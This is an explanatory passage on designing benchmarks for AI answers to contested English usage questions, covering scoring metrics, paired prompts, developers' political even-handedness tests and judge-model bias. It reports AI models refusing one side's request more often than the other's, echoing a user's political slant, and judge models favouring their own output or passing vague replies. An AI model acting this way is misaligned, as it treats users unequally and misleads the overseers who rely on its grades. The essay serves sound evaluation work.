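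Testers should keep the user's own wording and not fill in anything the user left out. For example, a question that doesn't say who the readers are tests whether the assistant notices the omission. Since most real questions have settled answers, testers need to add more contested ones and report the results for each kind separately.

Keeping only the questions that current models get wrong can distort comparisons between models. Burkert and colleagues kept only sentences that at least two of five models got wrong, and one of the five was from Meta. When they rescored all the models on the sentences that would have qualified without Meta's model, Meta's scores rose by about 0.11 relative to the rest.

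Next, panel members say whether they would accept each form in several stated situations, such as a letter to an American employer or a text message to a friend in Lagos. They aren't asked whether the form is contested, because they would have to guess what other people think. If nearly everyone gives the same verdict in every situation, the question is settled. If the verdict changes only from one situation to another, the answer depends on the variety of English or house style. If people disagree about the same situation, the question is contested.

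Someone should also check the main dictionaries and usage guides, because they may disagree about a form that the whole panel accepts.

Panel members should answer separately. In M-GATE, two linguists reviewed each sentence that a third had written, and they could see each other's responses. A single objection removed a sentence, and about 17% failed. Some were duplicates or had other defects, but a test of contested usage should keep any that failed because the linguists disagreed about the grammar.

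Testers should record how the panel split as well as the label. If 11 of 12 people accept a form, an assistant can mention the rare objector or not, but if only 7 accept it, the user needs to know about the disagreement. A small panel can also miss a real dispute. If a tenth of competent users reject a form, the chance that a panel of 12 includes none of them is 0.9¹², or about 28%. With 30 people, the chance falls to about 4%.

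Finally, the testers write a scoring guide. For each question it lists the forms that would suit the user, the norm behind them, who objects, and any claims that would be false. Graders then ask of every reply:

- Does it treat the question as settled, dependent or contested?
- Could the user act on it?
- Do the sources it cites exist, and do they support what it says?

Making a claim such as "*less* is wrong" counts as treating the question as settled, but recommending *fewer* doesn't. If the assistant asks the user something first, the tester gives a prepared reply and grades the next answer.

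### Scoring the answers

An assistant can fail in opposite directions, so it needs a score for each:

> false certainty rate = contested questions answered as if settled ÷ all contested questions
>
> false doubt rate = settled questions answered as if contested ÷ all settled questions

For questions that depend on variety or house style, graders can count how often the reply names the right norm. Two more scores cover helpfulness and evidence:

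> usable answers = replies that answer what the user asked and suit the readers ÷ all replies
>
> source accuracy = cited sources that exist and support the claim ÷ all cited sources

Suppose a test has 200 questions, of which 140 are settled, 20 are dependent and 40 are contested. One model always gives a ruling, another always says that both forms have their supporters, and a third tries to tell the kinds of question apart. All the numbers are invented:

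| | Always rules | Always hedges | Tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certainty | 40 of 40 (100%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| False doubt | 0 of 140 (0%) | 140 of 140 (100%) | 14 of 140 (10%) |
| Right norm named | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Usable answers | 190 of 200 (95%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 184 of 200 (92%) |
| Accurate sources | None cited | 60 of 120 (50%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
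| Treated as the right kind of question | 140 of 200 (70%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |

If the developer looked only at the last row, the model that always rules would seem quite good, although it misled users about every contested question. That row also depends heavily on the mix of questions. With 140 contested questions and 40 settled ones, the same habits would give the model that always rules 20%. The model that always hedges would get 70%, almost as much as the 75% for the model that tells the two kinds of question apart.

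Averaging the two error rates doesn't solve the problem, because the first two models would tie at 50%. M-GATE's main score, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), has the same limitation. Leaving out the dependent questions, and counting "contested" as the positive answer, it is:

> MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of contested questions treated as contested (28 for the third model), TN is settled questions treated as settled (126), FP is false doubt (14) and FN is false certainty (12). The third model scores 3,360 ÷ 5,697, or 0.59. A model that gives the same kind of answer every time scores 0 by convention. That score correctly shows that the first two models can't tell contested questions from settled ones, but it doesn't show the developer that one needs to hedge more and the other less.

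Judging models only by their usable answers is no better, because the model that always declares one usage correct ranks first. Reports of source accuracy should include the number of citations, because a model could score 100% with a single correct dictionary citation.

Forty contested questions is also a small sample. The third model's 30% has a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%, so a model with a rate of 20% might not really be better.

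### Asking the same question twice

These scores can miss a hidden preference. Paired tests change one detail of a question and compare the replies:

| What changes | Example | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The variety the user writes in | The user asks about *they suggested he should apply* in a message with British or American spelling | The facts about usage in each country |
| A political cue about the user | A lifelong conservative or a lifelong progressive asks about *chairman* for the same local newspaper | The facts, the recommendation and how much controversy the reply mentions |
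| The user's stated preference | The user is sure that "10 items or less" is wrong, or sure that it's fine | Whether the form is standard |

In the first pair, the recommended form may change, because spelling is a clue to who the readers are. If the user says the text is for an American university, the recommendation shouldn't change. This test differs from the convergence ratio, which measures whether a reply imitates the user's variety of English. A reply written entirely in American English can pass this test if it describes British usage correctly.

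Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* uses a similar method for politics, asking models the same question in several languages. In two of three rounds in September 2026, Qwen3.7 Plus answered in Russian that Romania had annulled an election, but answered in English and Romanian that it had not. The project checks accuracy separately from consistency across languages, since a model can give the same wrong answer in every language. A usage test also needs both checks, because an assistant that told both British and American users that *should* is a mistake would be consistent but wrong about British English.

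In the political pairs, the cue should describe the user, not the readers, because a conservative magazine may have good reason to want a different word. The two cues should also be equally strong, which they were not in some of the prompts in Watson and colleagues' experiment on "correct" language.

Testers can also pair different forms, such as *chairman* and *they* for a named person, and count how often the assistant mentions a controversy with each. Equal counts aren't necessarily fair, though, because more people may object to one form than the other. The panel's record shows how much disagreement the assistant should report in each answer.

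For the third pair, a simple measure is:

> flip rate = pairs in which the facts change ÷ all pairs

A model's answers vary even when the question stays the same, so testers should ask the identical question twice and see how often the facts change. If the facts change more often when the user's stated opinion changes, only the difference between the two rates shows the opinion's effect. Asking the question with no stated preference helps show which opinion changed the answer.

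### How developers test political even-handedness

The large developers already run tests like these on politics. For Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, such as a request to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policies and a matching one for the Republicans'. A model graded each pair of replies on three things:

- whether both got equally helpful, detailed and well-supported replies
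- whether the replies acknowledged opposing views
- whether the assistant refused either request

On equal treatment, the main measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 scored almost the same on this measure, but Opus acknowledged opposing views in 46% of replies and Grok in 34%. The comparison between companies is rough because some models had the instructions they get in their consumer apps and others had none.

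OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded to range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model scored the replies from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, with lower scores being better. One kind, "user escalation", means echoing and amplifying the user's slant, which is close to what a test with stated preferences would measure.

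The older models did worst, with o3 scoring 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107. The GPT-5 models' scores were about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. Even OpenAI's reference replies, which it wrote to illustrate objectivity, scored above zero. A usage test should likewise include answers from experienced language advisers, graded with names removed, to show what score a good human answer gets.

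OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that only about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude touch on politics or social issues. The false certainty rate avoids this problem by dividing by contested questions only, so thousands of correct spellings can't lower it.

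Claude's scores on Anthropic's test have since approached the maximum. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In October, scores reached 99% for the three Claude 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). A test that nearly every model passes can't show which model is better, so this one needs harder questions.

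The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run website, also tried 36 pairs of its own. Judge models from outside Anthropic passed Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 34 to 36 of them, but with so few pairs the confidence intervals ranged from 82% to 100%. On yes-or-no questions, the two Claude models sometimes declined to give either side a one-word answer. That is even-handed, but it doesn't help a user who asked for a one-word answer about *different than*.

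In the site's repeated runs, GPT-6 Luna declined the Republican version of one request for an email in 7 of 10 attempts and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. If those are the true rates, a tester who tried each version once would see no difference about a third of the time, because the model would decline both (7%) or neither (27%). Paired questions about usage therefore need several runs each.

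An outside study found much worse results for election answers. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% contained a factual error. These results are compatible with the developers' figures, because failing on one of the three counts was enough to fail an answer, and an assistant can treat both parties equally while citing poor sources about each.

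### Who grades, and how well they agree

M-GATE's linguists all had at least five years' professional experience, which suits them well to judging whether a sentence breaks a codified rule. A panel for contested usage also needs people who react to other people's language without studying it, such as employers and customers. It should include several speakers of each variety in the test, since one Nigerian can't show how much Nigerians disagree with each other. If the testers report each group's verdicts separately, a large group of American editors can't outvote everyone else.

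The panel can also judge whether an answer is fair. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called "maximum equal approval". The same percentage of people on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their view, and that percentage should be as high as possible. This standard would favour an answer about *less* approved by 75% of strict editors and 75% of relaxed ones over an answer approved by 50% of strict editors and 90% of relaxed ones.

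Testers should remove inaccurate answers before they ask whether the rest are fair, because approval doesn't show that an answer is accurate. Some strict editors may reject any answer that describes *less* as standard, however accurate, and the assistant could win them over only by saying something false. Testers also have to decide what the sides are, which is harder for *prepone* than for a dispute between two parties.

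Testers learn something about English when panel members disagree about *less*, but if graders disagree about whether a reply treated *less* as an error, the scoring guide probably needs a clearer instruction.

Graders agree fairly often in the published studies. Behzad and colleagues' two annotators agreed on the type of 92% of the questions they both labeled. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgments about equal treatment matched GPT-5's 92% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1's 94% of the time. People doing a similar task agreed with each other 85% of the time.

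Raw agreement can look better than it is, because graders who pass nearly everything will often agree by luck. If two graders each passed 90% of replies at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the remaining gap the graders close:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With 92% observed agreement and 82% expected by chance, kappa is about 0.56, which is much less impressive than 92%. The 82% figure depends on an assumed pass rate of 90%, but the calculation shows why a usage test should report kappa alongside raw agreement.

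Models may also agree because they share a bias. Several are already known:

- **Preferring their own work.** Burkert and colleagues cite evidence that models favour their own output when they act as judges. Anthropic's main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the models it graded.
- **Rewarding vagueness.** Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 sometimes passed replies that only said that an issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude marked the same replies down.
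- **Preferring the standard variety.** Reward models have scored standard English above African American English, and a judge with the same bias could penalise an accurate answer about a dialect.
- **Not knowing the language.** A judge that knows little Slovenian can't tell whether advice about Slovenian is right.

A judge's tendency to pass vague replies is especially serious here, because it would give high marks for neutrality to the model that always hedges. Human graders have biases too. The outside assessors, for example, often preferred a general chatbot's confident answers to the Dutch prototype's.

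Burkert and colleagues avoided the language problem in their translation test by having a model translate an English sentence into another language and back, so the judges only had to compare two English sentences. They also used three judges from different companies. A usage test can do the same, and it can simplify the judges' task by giving them the panel's verdicts and the scoring guide. The judges then only have to check whether a reply matches these, without deciding what is correct Slovenian. The testers should also remove the models' names and show any pair of replies in both orders, since judges can favour whichever comes first.

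### What the safeguards cost

Each improvement takes time or makes something else harder. These are rough estimates for a test of 200 questions, again with invented timings:

| Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|
| A panel of 30 instead of 12 | 200 hours of the members' time instead of 80, at two minutes a question |
| Keeping the questions private | Outsiders can't check the labels or repeat the test |
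| Ten runs of 60 paired questions | 1,200 replies to grade for each model instead of 120 |
| Two human graders for the 200 main replies | 20 hours for each model, at three minutes a reply |
| Three judge models instead of one | Three times the computing cost, and a way to resolve disagreements |
| Speakers of each variety to write the paired questions | Recruiting them, and fewer questions for the same money |

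A small language association could save money by using a judge model to grade the settled questions, where it only has to compare the reply with a known form. People should grade the contested ones, because a model may mistake a vague reply for a neutral one. The association could publish a tenth of its questions with the panel's verdicts, so that outsiders could challenge the method, and keep the rest private. It would have to replace some questions every year, as new dictionaries come out and people change their minds.
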